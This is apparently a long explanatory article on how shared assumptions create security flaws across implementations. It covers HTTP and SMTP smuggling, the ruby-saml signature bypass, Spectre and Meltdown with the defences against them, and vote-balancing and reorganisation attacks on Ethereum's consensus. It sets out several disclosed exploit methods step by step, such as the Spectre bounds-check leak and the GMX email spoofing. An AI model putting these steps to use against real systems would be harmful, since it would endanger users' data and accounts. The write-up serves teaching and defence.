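NGINX added that support in version 1.29.4, but operators have to switch HTTP/2 on. The same version began rejecting a malformed line break in chunked bodies, which NGINX described as a shift from compatibility to security. In March 2026, NGINX also changed its default for back ends from HTTP/1.0, which opened a new connection for each request, to HTTP/1.1 with reused connections. The change makes websites faster, but smuggling attacks depend on reused connections. Help Net Security's *What changed in nginx 1.30.0* lists both changes in the following release.

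Most of the attacks need a program that breaks the rules, as Jeffries says, but website operators cannot easily check every program in a chain, and new mistakes keep appearing. Cloudflare's *Fixing request smuggling vulnerabilities in Pingora OSS deployments* (2026) describes three more smuggling flaws, reported in December 2025, though Cloudflare's network was not affected. These flaws support Kettle's prediction that patching would not end the attacks.

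### One email that becomes two

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, marks the end of a message with a dot on a line by itself. In SMTP, a line break is two characters, carriage return (CR) and line feed (LF), so the marker is `CR LF . CR LF`. Unix systems traditionally end lines with LF alone, and some mail servers accept that too.

Timo Longin of the security company SEC Consult wondered whether something like request smuggling would work on email. As described in SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023), Longin opened accounts at a dozen email providers, sent unusual end markers through each, and compared what came out. The German provider GMX passed on LF . CR LF unchanged. This allowed the following attack:

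1. The attacker sends an email from a GMX account. Its text contains LF . CR LF, followed by the commands for a second email from admin@gmx.net.
2. GMX's server treats everything as the text of one message and forwards it.
3. The recipient's server, at Fastmail for example, ends the message at LF . CR LF and accepts the rest as a second email.

GMX's server sends the second email, so the email passes SPF, which checks the sending server's address against a list that the domain's owner publishes. An attacker could impersonate about 1.35 million domains through GMX and its parent company Ionos, and millions through Microsoft's Exchange Online. Exchange Online was harder to exploit because it used the vulnerable method only when the recipient's server lacked an alternative SMTP command that gives the message's length in advance. In a scan, about half of the Postfix servers and nearly all of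 the Sendmail servers lacked that command.

The standards prohibit the behaviour on both sides. One forbids lone CR or LF characters in a message, and another forbids servers from treating a lone LF as a line break, "even in the name of improved robustness". GMX fixed its server in about ten days. Microsoft rated the problem as moderate because the attack also needed a lenient recipient, and fixed it by mid-October 2023. Cisco's email gateway turned CR . CR into a valid end marker by default, and Cisco kept this behaviour, which it called a feature.

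According to a mailing-list post published by Openwall (2023), the attack breaks the integrity of an email system rather than a single product, which can make it harder to understand. This may help explain why disclosure was difficult. SEC Consult published the details in December after consulting CERT/CC, and later admitted that it had misjudged how widespread the problem was.

### Two parsers inside one login

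A parser differential can also arise within a single program. SAML is a standard that lets a company's login service identify users to other websites. The login service sends a statement of who the user is, as an XML document, through the user's own browser, so it must prevent the user from changing the name. It calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the statement, puts the hash in a separate block and signs that block. The website then checks both that the signature matches the block and that the hash matches the statement.

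The library ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, for these checks. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how two researchers independently noticed this while GitHub was considering the library in 2024. Each then found a different way to make the parsers disagree. GitHub Security Lab explains that the same search of the same document could return different elements. In one attack, the document had an extra signature element that only Nokogiri found, so the library combined pieces from two places:

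| What the library read | Parser | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Signed block | Nokogiri | Genuine |
| Signature | REXML | Genuine |
| Statement naming the user | Nokogiri | Forged |
| Expected hash of the statement | REXML | Forged |

The genuine signature matches the genuine block, and the forged hash matches the forged statement, so both checks pass even though nobody signed the forged hash. An attacker with any valid signature from the login service, such as one from an ordinary user's login, could log in as anyone. The flaw was exploitable in GitLab, a software development platform.

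Even with two parsers, the library could have prevented the attack by taking the expected hash from the block it had just verified. The repaired version of March 2025 still contained both parsers because removing one would have broken compatibility with existing programs. GitHub partly blames SAML, whose two-stage check makes it easy to verify one thing and use another.

### Should programs accept malformed input?

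Much of this leniency follows the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Its earliest form in the RFC series, from 1980, came directly after a warning that people might interpret the specification differently. Tolerance helped early programs work together while the specifications were still imperfect.

Thomson and Schinazi argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023) that this tolerance does damage over time. If existing servers accept a certain mistake, new programs can make it without anyone noticing. Later servers must then accept it too, or they lose users. Some TLS servers, for instance, had a bug that made them disconnect when a ClientHello ended with an empty field, and it was so common that client makers had to arrange the message to avoid triggering it. If most servers reject mistakes instead, the author of a faulty program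 discovers the problem immediately and has to fix it.

Thomson and Schinazi still want programs to survive faulty input and attacks, but they do not want programs to guess what a malformed message means. They want the specification to state exactly how to handle such a message, which can be done without disconnecting. The standard for BGP, which routers use to exchange routes, originally required a router to end the session after an invalid update. Many operators' routers dropped only the affected route instead, and a later standard adopted this behavior with precise rules.

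Strictness can also cut off devices that nobody can update. When the Internet Architecture Board approved RFC 9413, support was "broad but not unanimous" because of concerns about how widely its advice applied. Those concerns are reasonable for old equipment, but less so for a front-end server that protects other people's accounts.

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed language-theoretic security around 2011. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. A program should check the whole input against those rules before acting on any of it, and designers should keep the rules simple enough to prove that two parsers are equivalent.

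The marker that ends an email is a small example. A parser that looks for CR LF . CR LF only has to track how much of the marker it has just read, so it has six possible states, from nothing to the complete marker. A lenient parser that looks for LF . CR LF has five. A tool can follow both parsers at once through at most 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of states and check whether one ever finishes without the other. In this case, only the lenient parser finishes after the four characters LF . CR LF, the sequence that worked between GMX and Fastmail. If no reachable combination showed a disagreement, the two parsers would find the same end in every possible message.

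For more complicated formats, such a proof may be impossible. Context-free grammars are a common way to describe nested structures, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of such grammars whether they allow the same inputs. A proof would also have to compare the results of parsing, because both servers in the HTTP example accept the message but divide it differently.

### Comparing programs and chaining them

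Running several programs on the same inputs can expose a disagreement before an attacker uses it. Longin's comparison of email providers worked this way, as does the voting in N-version programming. Some differences will be harmless, as in the consistent comparison problem. Testing can also reveal disagreements only on the inputs tested.

In a chain, each program acts on what the previous one passed along, and nobody compares their readings. Adding programs therefore increases the risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each neighbouring pair has an independent 5 per cent chance of an exploitable disagreement. A chain of k programs has k − 1 such pairs, so the chance of at least one is:

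1 − 0.95^(k − 1)

This gives 5 per cent for two programs and about 14 per cent for four. In the first section's model, by contrast, each additional program made it less likely that all would fail together.

Buying every program from one company does not remove the risk, because even Akamai's own servers disagreed with each other. A front end can reduce the risk by rejecting ambiguous messages and rewriting the rest in one standard form before passing them on. Kettle thinks that this would help but that many operators avoid it because they fear breaking old clients.

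## Why did competing processor makers share the same flaw?

Competing products can share a flaw even if no specification requires anything unsafe. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let a program read memory it shouldn't be able to access. Spectre worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on phone chips based on Arm's designs. Their circuits differ, and Arm's processors use a different instruction set from the other two. But they all save time by starting work before it is certain that the program needs it.

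### How discarded work leaves a trace

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Processors therefore keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are smaller and much faster. A program can tell whether a value is in the cache by timing the read.

Programs often reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a condition such as whether x is less than 16. If the value needed for the comparison hasn't arrived from memory, a branch predictor guesses the outcome from past outcomes, and the processor continues along the guessed path. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores its registers (its working storage) from a saved copy, and the program continues as if the wrong path had never run. However, data that the discarded instructions loaded into the cache stays there.

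Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, illustrate the first variant of the attack with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a bounds check, which stops anyone from reading beyond the end of array1, a numbered list of values. Suppose that array1 has 16 entries and that a secret letter T, which computers store as the number 84, lies somewhere beyond its end. An attacker who can choose x proceeds as follows:

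1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of x, so the predictor starts to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker clears array1_size and array2 from the cache, then supplies an x that points to the secret.
3. While array1_size is on its way from memory, the processor assumes that the check will pass. It reads the secret, 84, and then reads position 84 × 256 = 21,504 of array2.
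4. The value of array1_size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its results, but position 21,504 of array2 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible positions. Only position 21,504 is fast, so the secret is 84.

The code has no bug and would be safe if the processor executed it strictly in order. Kocher and colleagues' unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second this way. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome browser process running it.

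The second variant exploits indirect branches, which jump to an address that the program looks up as it runs. The attacker trains the predictor so that the victim's program speculatively jumps to a piece of its own code that leaks data.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the attack of the same name on Intel processors. The attack gets past the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. For speed, operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space and rely on the processor to block access. The attacker's program tries to read a byte of kernel memory. Before the processor blocks the read, the next instructions have already used the byte to choose a position in an array, as in Spectre. The program recovers from the resulting error and times reads from the array to work out the byte.

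Lipp and colleagues used Meltdown to read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second, with 0.02 per cent of bytes wrong, and recovered passwords saved in Firefox. Because the kernel's memory usually included a map of all physical memory, an attacker could read other programs' data too. Unlike Spectre, Meltdown needs no suitable code in the victim's program.

### A habit that no manual required

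Processors and software are connected by a specification called the instruction set architecture (ISA). Intel and AMD processors use x86, and Arm has its own. *Granite* (2026), a paper on verifying processors, explains that an ISA defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. Designers may optimise as they like, provided that the results match those of executing the instructions in sequence. The manuals gave no binding guarantees about timing or traces in the cache, so a processor could leak secrets and still conform. Lipp and colleagues therefore attributed Meltdown to the hardware implementation and found no security problem at the ISA level.

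No ISA required speculation either. A simple processor that waits for every bounds check also conforms, and Spectre cannot affect it. Makers of fast processors speculated because waiting would have wasted much of their chips' capacity. Out-of-order execution, a related technique, goes back to an algorithm Robert Tomasulo published in 1967. Designers believed undoing the official results of a wrong guess was enough, and for decades they treated bad predictions mainly as a performance problem.

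This shared habit worked like an unwritten specification. Under the classification used so far, the flaw was permitted, since a maker could avoid it and still run the same software. But few customers would have bought a processor without speculation, so competition constrained makers almost as much as a written requirement would have.

RISC-V, a newer instruction set that any company may use, is a good test of this explanation. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) examined all the commercially available RISC-V processors that execute instructions out of order: SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. All were vulnerable to Spectre attacks, although many people had assumed that such chips were too simple to be. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that one attack read kernel memory from the C910 at 338 bytes a second. The different instruction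 set and makers gave no protection because the designers had adopted the same technique.

The RISC-V instruction set also has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, so the researchers had to find by experiment which existing instructions happened to stop it. Programmers for Intel processors had a similar problem in 2018. The lfence instruction appeared to block speculation, but its definition did not guarantee this. After reading a draft of the Spectre paper, Intel's engineers said they would revise the definition to include this behavior.

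### Why Meltdown spared AMD

Lipp and colleagues could not reproduce Meltdown on AMD or Arm processors, but thought a faster version of their attack might succeed. Arm and IBM later confirmed that some of their processors were vulnerable. AMD said its own were not, because they block unauthorized reads of privileged memory even during speculative execution.

A simpler experiment by Lipp and colleagues shows how much the designs had in common. Their program caused an error and then read from an ordinary array it was allowed to use. On AMD and Arm processors as well as Intel's, the read left a trace in the cache, although according to the processors' specifications it never happened. AMD's processors therefore also executed instructions past an error, but did not pass forbidden data to them. Diversity protected AMD's customers from Meltdown, because each maker had decided separately whether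 to check permission early, but not from Spectre, in which the victim's program speculatively reads data it is allowed to read.

In 2021, researchers did report a leak similar to Meltdown on AMD processors, but AMD considered the existing defences sufficient.

### Disclosure and the first repairs

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported the problem to processor makers in June 2017. Academic researchers found Meltdown independently, and their work on Spectre partly overlapped with his. The companies planned to announce the attacks on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January because public changes to Linux had drawn attention. The flaws had stayed secret for seven months, about twice as long as the DNS flaw of 2008.

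*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes that a defence against Meltdown predates the attack. In 2017, Gruss and colleagues proposed KAISER, now called kernel page-table isolation, a change to Linux meant to stop attackers from discovering where the kernel was in memory. It removes almost all of the kernel from each program's address space, so Meltdown has almost nothing to read. Linux, Windows and Apple's operating systems all adopted versions of it.

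With this defence, the processor must switch between two memory maps whenever a program calls the kernel, so programs that make frequent kernel calls tend to slow down most. In January 2018, Red Hat measured the combined slowdown from the Meltdown and Spectre patches at 8 to 19 per cent for database transactions and similar work, but 2 to 5 per cent for heavy numerical computing.

Spectre was harder to repair. For the first variant, programmers can put a barrier such as lfence after a bounds check, or force the array index x into the valid range. If the array has 16 entries, keeping only the last four binary digits of x gives a number from 0 to 15 even if the processor guesses wrongly. But someone has to find every dangerous check. Kocher and colleagues warned that inserting barriers after all branches instead would severely reduce performance. In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution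 War*, Randal (2023) judged that Meltdown-type attacks had proved tractable and contrasted them with Spectre-type attacks.

### Defences with a shared assumption

The second variant of Spectre led to a long series of defences and ways around them. *TONTOU* traces this history and adds a new attack, which Trujillo and Yan presented in August 2026. The table simplifies their account. A "return" is the jump back to where a program called a function.

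| Defence | What it does | Attacks that got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Replaces indirect jumps with returns that have a safe prediction | Retbleed |
| jmp2ret (AMD) | Sends every return through one place, whose prediction it cleans on entry to the kernel | Inception |
| saferet (AMD) | Sets a safe prediction just before each return | Interrupt injection |
| Enhanced IBRS (Intel) | Separates the kernel's predictions from those of other programs | Branch History Injection, Branch Privilege Injection |
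| Clearing or isolating the branch history (Intel) | Keeps a program's past jumps from influencing predictions in the kernel | Training Solo, interrupt injection |

*Branch Privilege Injection*, from August 2025, exploited a race condition. Recent Intel processors update their predictions with a slight delay, so an attacker could make the processor label an ordinary program's prediction as the kernel's. The attack worked on six generations of Intel processors with up-to-date Linux and leaked 5.6 kilobytes a second on one of them.

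Trujillo and Yan's own attack, interrupt injection, works because most of the defences clean or isolate the predictor but don't stop it from being contaminated before its next use. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel during that gap. The processor then runs the kernel's interrupt-handling code, and the attacker uses the predictions that code leaves behind. On AMD's Zen 2 processors, the gap was only two instructions wide, but Trujillo and Yan still read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second, and in five of ten attempts they found the file that holds the scrambled administrator password.

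Intel's and AMD's defences work quite differently, but both relied on this assumption, much as the designers of the original processors had shared the belief that undoing a wrong guess was enough. Differences between implementations still mattered. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that one of Intel's newer protections withstood the attack on one generation of processors and failed on another.

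AMD released a patch. Arm told Trujillo and Yan that it does not "actively protect against" this type of leak. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) states that its existing guidance covers the behaviour and that it has seen no complete real-world attack on its processors. Intel is right that the evidence against its products is weaker, since Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions on them but stole data only on AMD's. But they point out that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences do not stop the attack.

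Other recent attacks also show that the class remains open:

- **Virtual machines.** Researchers at ETH Zurich found that AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake did not fully separate the predictions of a cloud customer's virtual machine from those of the host, according to Semiconductor Engineering.
- **Code generated on the fly.** Browsers and the Linux kernel contain compilers that create machine code as a program runs. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that a processor can keep predictions for code that such a compiler has since deleted, and then jump speculatively to the wrong place in the new code. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, names all three designs as affected.
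- **Shared cloud servers.** In August 2026, The Hacker News reported a remote Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' programs side by side. It leaked a login token from another customer's program at 12 bits a second. At that rate, a token of 300 characters would take a little over three minutes.

Vendors sometimes reply that such work recombines known problems. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* makes this point about a technique that chains small pieces of speculatively executed code. AMD regards the technique as an extension of the first Spectre variant. That is fair, but it also means that attackers can still build on the original weakness. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work for AMD, say existing defences against the second variant are often ad hoc and too specific to one attack and one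 processor design. They propose making secrets harder for speculatively executed code to reach on any hardware.

### Writing down what may leak

In 2018, Kocher and colleagues called for instruction sets to specify what a processor may and may not reveal. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) supplied a framework for doing this. A leakage contract lists what an attacker may learn when a program runs, such as the memory addresses it uses. Programmers must keep secrets out of everything on the list, and the processor must reveal nothing else.

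Let C(p, s) be the information that the contract allows to leak when program p starts with memory contents s, and let H(p, s) be everything that an attacker can measure on the actual processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of memory contents s₁ and s₂:

C(p, s₁) = C(p, s₂) implies H(p, s₁) = H(p, s₂)

In other words, if the permitted leaks do not distinguish two secrets, the hardware must not distinguish them either. Take the bounds-check example with an x beyond the end of array1, and compare a secret of 84 with a secret of 85:

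| The contract lets an attacker see | Position read in array2 if the secret is 84 | If it is 85 | Who must prevent the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses used when the program runs in order | None | None | The processor's maker |
| Those addresses, and any used after a wrong guess | 21,504 | 21,760 | The programmer |

Under the first contract, the permitted leaks are the same whatever the secret is, so a processor whose cache reveals the secret violates the contract. Under the second, the permitted leaks depend on the secret, so the processor conforms and the program needs a barrier. Either contract would establish whether the processor or the program is responsible for preventing the leak, which the ISAs of 2018 did not.

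The first contract makes programs easier to write but restricts the hardware. The second lets makers keep fast designs, provided programmers have a reliable way to control speculation. Davoli, Bognar and colleagues (2026) propose a new instruction for this, dfence, which would block the first variant of Spectre and another that exploits wrong guesses about unfinished writes to memory. *SpecIBT* (2026) presents a formally verified software defence. It notes that new attacks still sometimes succeed even against the Linux kernel, after years of work on Spectre, often because defences rely on unclear or overly optimistic assumptions.

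Researchers have checked some hardware, mainly open-source designs, against contracts. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) derives a contract from the processor's design and proves that the processor obeys it. The contract has to be sound, meaning it covers every leak. It should also be precise, because a contract that allowed everything to leak would be true of any processor and useless to programmers. This method covers only leaks from instructions that officially run, so it cannot describe what a processor may reveal after a wrong guess.

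*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) does address speculation, by checking a processor's circuit description against contracts like the one in the table's first row. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests designs before manufacture by running many generated programs, which can expose contract violations but cannot prove that none exist.

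A contract can also omit a real leak, just as the security proof of WPA2 omitted the installation of keys. *Granite* cites HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code, which assumes multiplying two whole numbers always takes the same time. On some Arm and older x86 processors, the time depends on the numbers, so a program can meet every condition of its proof and still reveal a secret.

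## Can Ethereum's consensus be attacked when every client is correct?

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain without a central operator. At least five teams have written programs, called clients, for its consensus protocol, the rules the computers use to agree on that record. The protocol's designers published security proofs in 2020, but one of these relied on an assumption about timing, as the verified code in HACL* does. The proof assumed that network delays are random. Later that year, researchers showed that an attacker who can influence the delays could stop Ethereum from making any transaction final, even if every client follows the specification.

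### How Gasper works

Ethereum has used proof of stake since September 2022. Anyone who deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, can run a validator, which proposes blocks of transactions and votes on them. A validator's voting power is proportional to its deposit, called its stake. If a validator provably breaks certain rules, for instance by proposing two blocks at once, the protocol destroys some of its stake. This penalty is called slashing. An honest validator is one that follows the protocol.

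*Combining GHOST and Casper* (Buterin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2020) named the protocol Gasper. It divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, one randomly chosen validator proposes a block, which points to an earlier block as its parent. A committee of about one thirty-second of all validators then casts votes, called attestations, so each validator votes once per epoch. Ethereum now has over a million validators, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of faster designs, explains that this many makes traditional methods of reaching finality infeasible.

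Each attestation contains two votes. One is for the newest block that the validator considers part of the main chain. If two blocks have the same parent, the chain forks, and the client uses a fork-choice rule called LMD-GHOST to choose a branch. At each fork, the client takes the branch with more votes, counting only the latest vote from each validator. A vote for a block also counts for all its ancestors.

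The other vote is for a checkpoint, normally the first block of an epoch. A checkpoint becomes justified once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it, and final once a later checkpoint that builds on it is justified too. A transaction takes about 16 minutes on average to become final.

Buterin and colleagues proved that two conflicting blocks can become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake provably break the rules and can be slashed. The attacks below stop new blocks from becoming final, or replace recent blocks that are not final yet, so they do not contradict that proof. The proof that new blocks would probably keep becoming final depended on random delays.

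### Keeping the vote tied

Neu, Tas and Tse (2020), in *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols*, described a balancing attack, which keeps honest validators split between two branches. It relies on three assumptions about the network:

- The attacker knows when validators vote, which the protocol itself fixes.
- The attacker can deliver a message to a chosen validator just before it votes.
- Honest validators cannot forward that message to one another before they vote.

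Every message still arrives within a known maximum delay, so this is a standard model in research on consensus.

As an example, suppose each committee has 100 honest validators and a few that belong to the attacker:

1. In slot 0, the attacker's proposer creates two blocks, Left and Right, and shows each to half of the committee. The honest votes split 50 to 50. Two of the attacker's validators also vote, one for each block, but keep their votes secret.
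2. Just before the vote in slot 1, the attacker sends the secret Left vote to half of the new committee and the secret Right vote to the other half. One half counts 51 to 50 for Left and votes Left. The other counts 51 to 50 for Right and votes Right.
3. All the votes eventually reach everyone, and the total is 101 to 101. The attacker repeats the trick in slot 2 with votes held back from slot 1.

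At the end of the epoch, neither branch has two thirds of the votes, so no checkpoint is justified. In later epochs, each honest validator's new vote replaces its old one. The attacker only has to ensure that, in each validator's view, the branch it last voted for is still ahead.

To start the attack, the attacker must control the first proposer of an epoch and about six validators in every slot. When there are many validators, the chance of this in a given epoch is roughly the attacker's share of the stake. An attacker with 1 per cent would therefore wait 100 epochs on average, or about 11 hours. The attacker loses some stake for proposing two blocks in one slot, but Neu and colleagues mention variants that involve no punishable act.

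Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin called the network assumptions "highly contrived in practice". Neu and colleagues countered that a state or a malicious network provider might have at least some control over delays. *Three Attacks on Proof-of-Stake Ethereum* (Schwarz-Schilling, Neu and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the attacker doesn't need to control delays. It can instead broadcast one secret vote to everybody, timed so that about half of the committee receives it before voting.

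This split is less exact, so the attacker needs extra votes to restore the tie. If W validators each pick one of the two branches at random, the gap between the branches is typically about √W votes. That is 10 per cent of a committee of 100 and 1 per cent of a committee of 10,000. Adding validators therefore reduces the share of the stake an attacker needs.

To check whether message delays were predictable enough for an attacker to exploit, Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues ran the same kind of messaging software as Ethereum on 750 machines in 15 Amazon data-centre regions. Messages from one sender reached half the machines after about 100 milliseconds, with little variation. In a simulation based on these measurements, an attacker with 15 per cent of the stake could stall the chain for dozens of slots even when its timing was wrong by up to 10 milliseconds.

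### Replacing a block that does not exist yet

A reorganisation replaces recent blocks with a competing branch. Replacing a block after seeing it is difficult in Ethereum, because a whole committee quickly votes for it. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues instead prepared the reorganisation in advance, by withholding a block, a tactic already known from proof-of-work blockchains such as Bitcoin:

1. In slot 1 it is the attacker's turn to propose. The attacker builds block A on block 0 and votes for it with one validator, but keeps both secret. The honest committee sees no new block and votes for block 0.
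2. In slot 2, an honest proposer builds block B on block 0. The attacker now publishes A and the vote for it.
3. A and B have the same parent, so the votes for block 0 favour neither. A has one vote. B has none, because clients count votes only from the next slot onwards. The committee votes for A.
4. The next proposer builds on A, and the network discards B.

The attacker must get A to most of the committee before B arrives. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues think this is feasible if the attacker broadcasts from many points in the network. They calculated that someone with 200 of the 230,000 validators active at the time, or 0.09 per cent, had a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one opportunity to attack on any given day. An attacker who could also control network delays and split the vote would need only 19 validators to replace ten blocks in a row.

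The attacker can profit because publishing a block later leaves more time to collect transactions with high fees. An earlier attack, described in *Low-cost attacks on Ethereum 2.0 by sub-1/3 stakeholders* (2021), needed far more validators, but the Ethereum Foundation cited it when proposing a change to the fork-choice rule.

Ryan (2021) responded for the Foundation in *Finalized no. 31*, calling the attacks serious and saying a fix must be in place before proof of stake began securing Ethereum's transactions. He also regretted that the paper had been published without describing the fixes or the practical impact. He thought the fork-choice rule relied so heavily on attestations that a few of them could change which fork it chose.

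### What the proposer boost changed

As a fix, developers chose the proposer boost, which gives the current slot's block extra weight until the end of the slot if the block arrives on time. The boost was originally worth 70 per cent of a committee's votes and is now worth 40 per cent.

With a committee of 1,000, the boost adds 400 votes. In step 3 above, the committee would compare 400 votes for B with one for A and choose B. The boost also breaks the tie in the original balancing attack, since a few secret votes cannot outweigh it.

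The attacker can save up secret votes by proposing several blocks in a row. An attacker with 0.09 per cent of the validators has on average less than one vote in each committee of 1,000, and would need about 460 consecutive slots to collect more than 400. An attacker with 15 per cent of the stake needs only three slots, which yield 450 votes. At that stake, three attacker slots followed by an honest one would occur by chance about 20 times a day. The boost therefore protects against small attackers much more reliably than against large ones.

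It also created a new opportunity, the sandwich attack. The attacker withholds a block, lets an honest proposer publish the next one, and then proposes again on top of the hidden block. This time the attacker's branch gets the boost. Let α be the attacker's share of the stake and b the boost as a fraction of a committee. The hidden branch has α votes from each of two slots plus the boost, while the honest block has 1 − α votes. The attack succeeds if:

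2α + b > 1 − α, or α > (1 − b)/3

| Boost | Stake needed to replace a block with one hidden block | Stake needed for a sandwich attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | A single vote | More than 33 per cent |
| 70 per cent | More than 70 per cent | More than 10 per cent |
| 40 per cent | More than 40 per cent | More than 20 per cent |

A larger boost makes it harder to replace a block with a hidden one but makes the sandwich attack easier. Developers reduced the boost from 70 to 40 per cent because of that attack, according to *Available Attestation* by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

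An attacker could also pay for votes. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes contracts on the blockchain that would pay validators to vote as the attacker wishes, and generalises the inequality above. An attacker with 10 per cent of the stake would have to bribe slightly more than one in nine of the remaining validators to pass the 20 per cent threshold.

### Conflicting votes

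If a validator cast two votes for the same slot, clients used to keep whichever they received first. Neu, Tas and Tse used this rule to revive the balancing attack in *Two Attacks On Proof-of-Stake GHOST/Ethereum* (2022). In their example, the attacker controls 20 of the 100 members of each committee, and the boost is worth 70 votes.

The attacker happens to propose five blocks in a row. In the first four slots, its validators secretly vote for both Left and Right, which produces 80 votes for each branch. In the fifth slot, the attacker publishes both sets so that half of the honest validators receive the Left votes first and half receive the Right votes first. Suppose an honest proposer then extends Left:

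| Votes received first | Weight of Left | Weight of Right | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80 + 70 = 150 | 0 | Left |
| Right | 0 + 70 = 70 | 80 | Right |

The honest validators stay split even after all the votes have reached everyone, because each client ignores the votes that arrived later. A boost of 40 would not have stopped this, and the attacker would have needed three slots of secret votes instead of four.

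Dropping the rule that only each validator's latest vote counts would not have solved the problem either. Neu and colleagues found an "avalanche" attack on a version of the protocol without that rule, in which the attacker reuses its turns to propose blocks to create new conflicting ones. With six withheld blocks, the attacker could displace twelve honest ones.

Developers responded with equivocation discounting, which makes clients ignore a validator's conflicting votes. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) credits this change with stopping the earlier attacks, but presents new ones that need only one proposer and no conflicting votes.

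### Discarding a branch whatever its votes

Other attacks exploit the link between checkpoints and the fork-choice rule. A client discards any branch that has not justified the latest justified checkpoint the client knows of, no matter how many votes the branch has. The client updates its record of the latest justified checkpoint when a branch enters a new epoch.

By about the 22nd slot of an epoch, a branch can contain enough votes to justify that epoch's checkpoint. An attacker who proposes the first block of the next epoch can build on the block from slot 22 and skip the last ten blocks. The new block makes clients justify the checkpoint on the attacker's branch. The honest branch contains the same votes, but clients have not processed them there yet, so they discard that branch.

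In a related attack, an attacker who withholds the last blocks of an epoch could remove up to 32 honest blocks. Ethereum's Capella upgrade changed the rule so that clients keep a branch if it contains enough votes from the previous epoch. Researchers then found the staircase attack, in which an attacker with 29.6 per cent of the stake could eventually deprive all honest validators of their rewards. The next upgrade, Deneb, made this attack harder to repeat but did not fully prevent it.

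Zhang and colleagues criticise these repairs for addressing one problem at a time, often without formal proof. The sandwich and staircase attacks support that criticism, since each exploited an earlier repair.

### Tests, the live network and several clients

The evidence for the original balancing attack was a written argument and a simulation of how soon an attacker could start it. The version in which the attacker does not control delays was simulated using measurements from a replica network. Zhang and colleagues ran known reorganisation attacks on the code of Prysm, a widely used client, in tests with up to 16,384 validators. None of these experiments ran on the live network.

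The live network's best-known disruption came instead from client bugs. In May 2023, faults in Prysm and Teku, which together ran more than half of all validators, temporarily stopped blocks from becoming final. Three other clients, Lighthouse, Nimbus and Lodestar, kept working, and more than 90 per cent of slots still received a block. Zanolini's *Why Ethereum Needs a Dynamically Available Protocol* attributes this both to client diversity and to a protocol that continues with whichever validators are online.

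Finality requires two thirds of the stake, so if every client has less than a third, a bug that takes one of them offline cannot stop finality. The incident shows that having five clients is not enough to protect finality if too many validators use the same two.

Even an equal split of validators among five clients would not have helped against the balancing attack. The attacker needs honest validators to follow the fork-choice rule, and every correct client applies the same one. If one team had written its own safer rule, validators running its client would sometimes have voted for a different branch from everyone else, which loses validators rewards and can itself split the network. The safer rule also could not have saved a block from a reorganisation, because the votes of validators running other clients would still have decided which branch won. The flaw is therefore a required one in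 the classification used so far.

The boost was easier to introduce than many fixes for flaws that a specification requires. Ryan explained that it changed only the fork choice, which would behave the same under normal conditions, so it did not need a hard fork, an upgrade that everyone must install by a fixed date. But it could protect the chain only once enough validators had installed it.

### Plans to replace Gasper

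Zhang and colleagues propose a smaller change. A block would count as stable if the next block included votes for it from more than a third of its committee. If fewer than a third of the committee are malicious, at least one of those votes must be honest. Clients would prefer the longest chain of stable blocks, so a few well-timed votes would no longer be enough to make them choose a hidden block. They prove that this prevents reorganisations as long as messages arrive within a known time. Without that time limit, no protocol can guarantee this, because clients can't tell a slow proposer from one who is withholding a block.

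Zanolini, who is working on a complete successor, argues that the patches have not fixed the flaw in LMD-GHOST. His design separates two jobs that Gasper combines. A random committee of about 256 validators would produce blocks quickly, and all validators would finalise them in a separate process. Two layers are unavoidable because a validator that stops receiving messages from others cannot tell whether they are offline or cut off by a network failure. It can continue and risk a conflicting history, or wait and risk stopping the chain.

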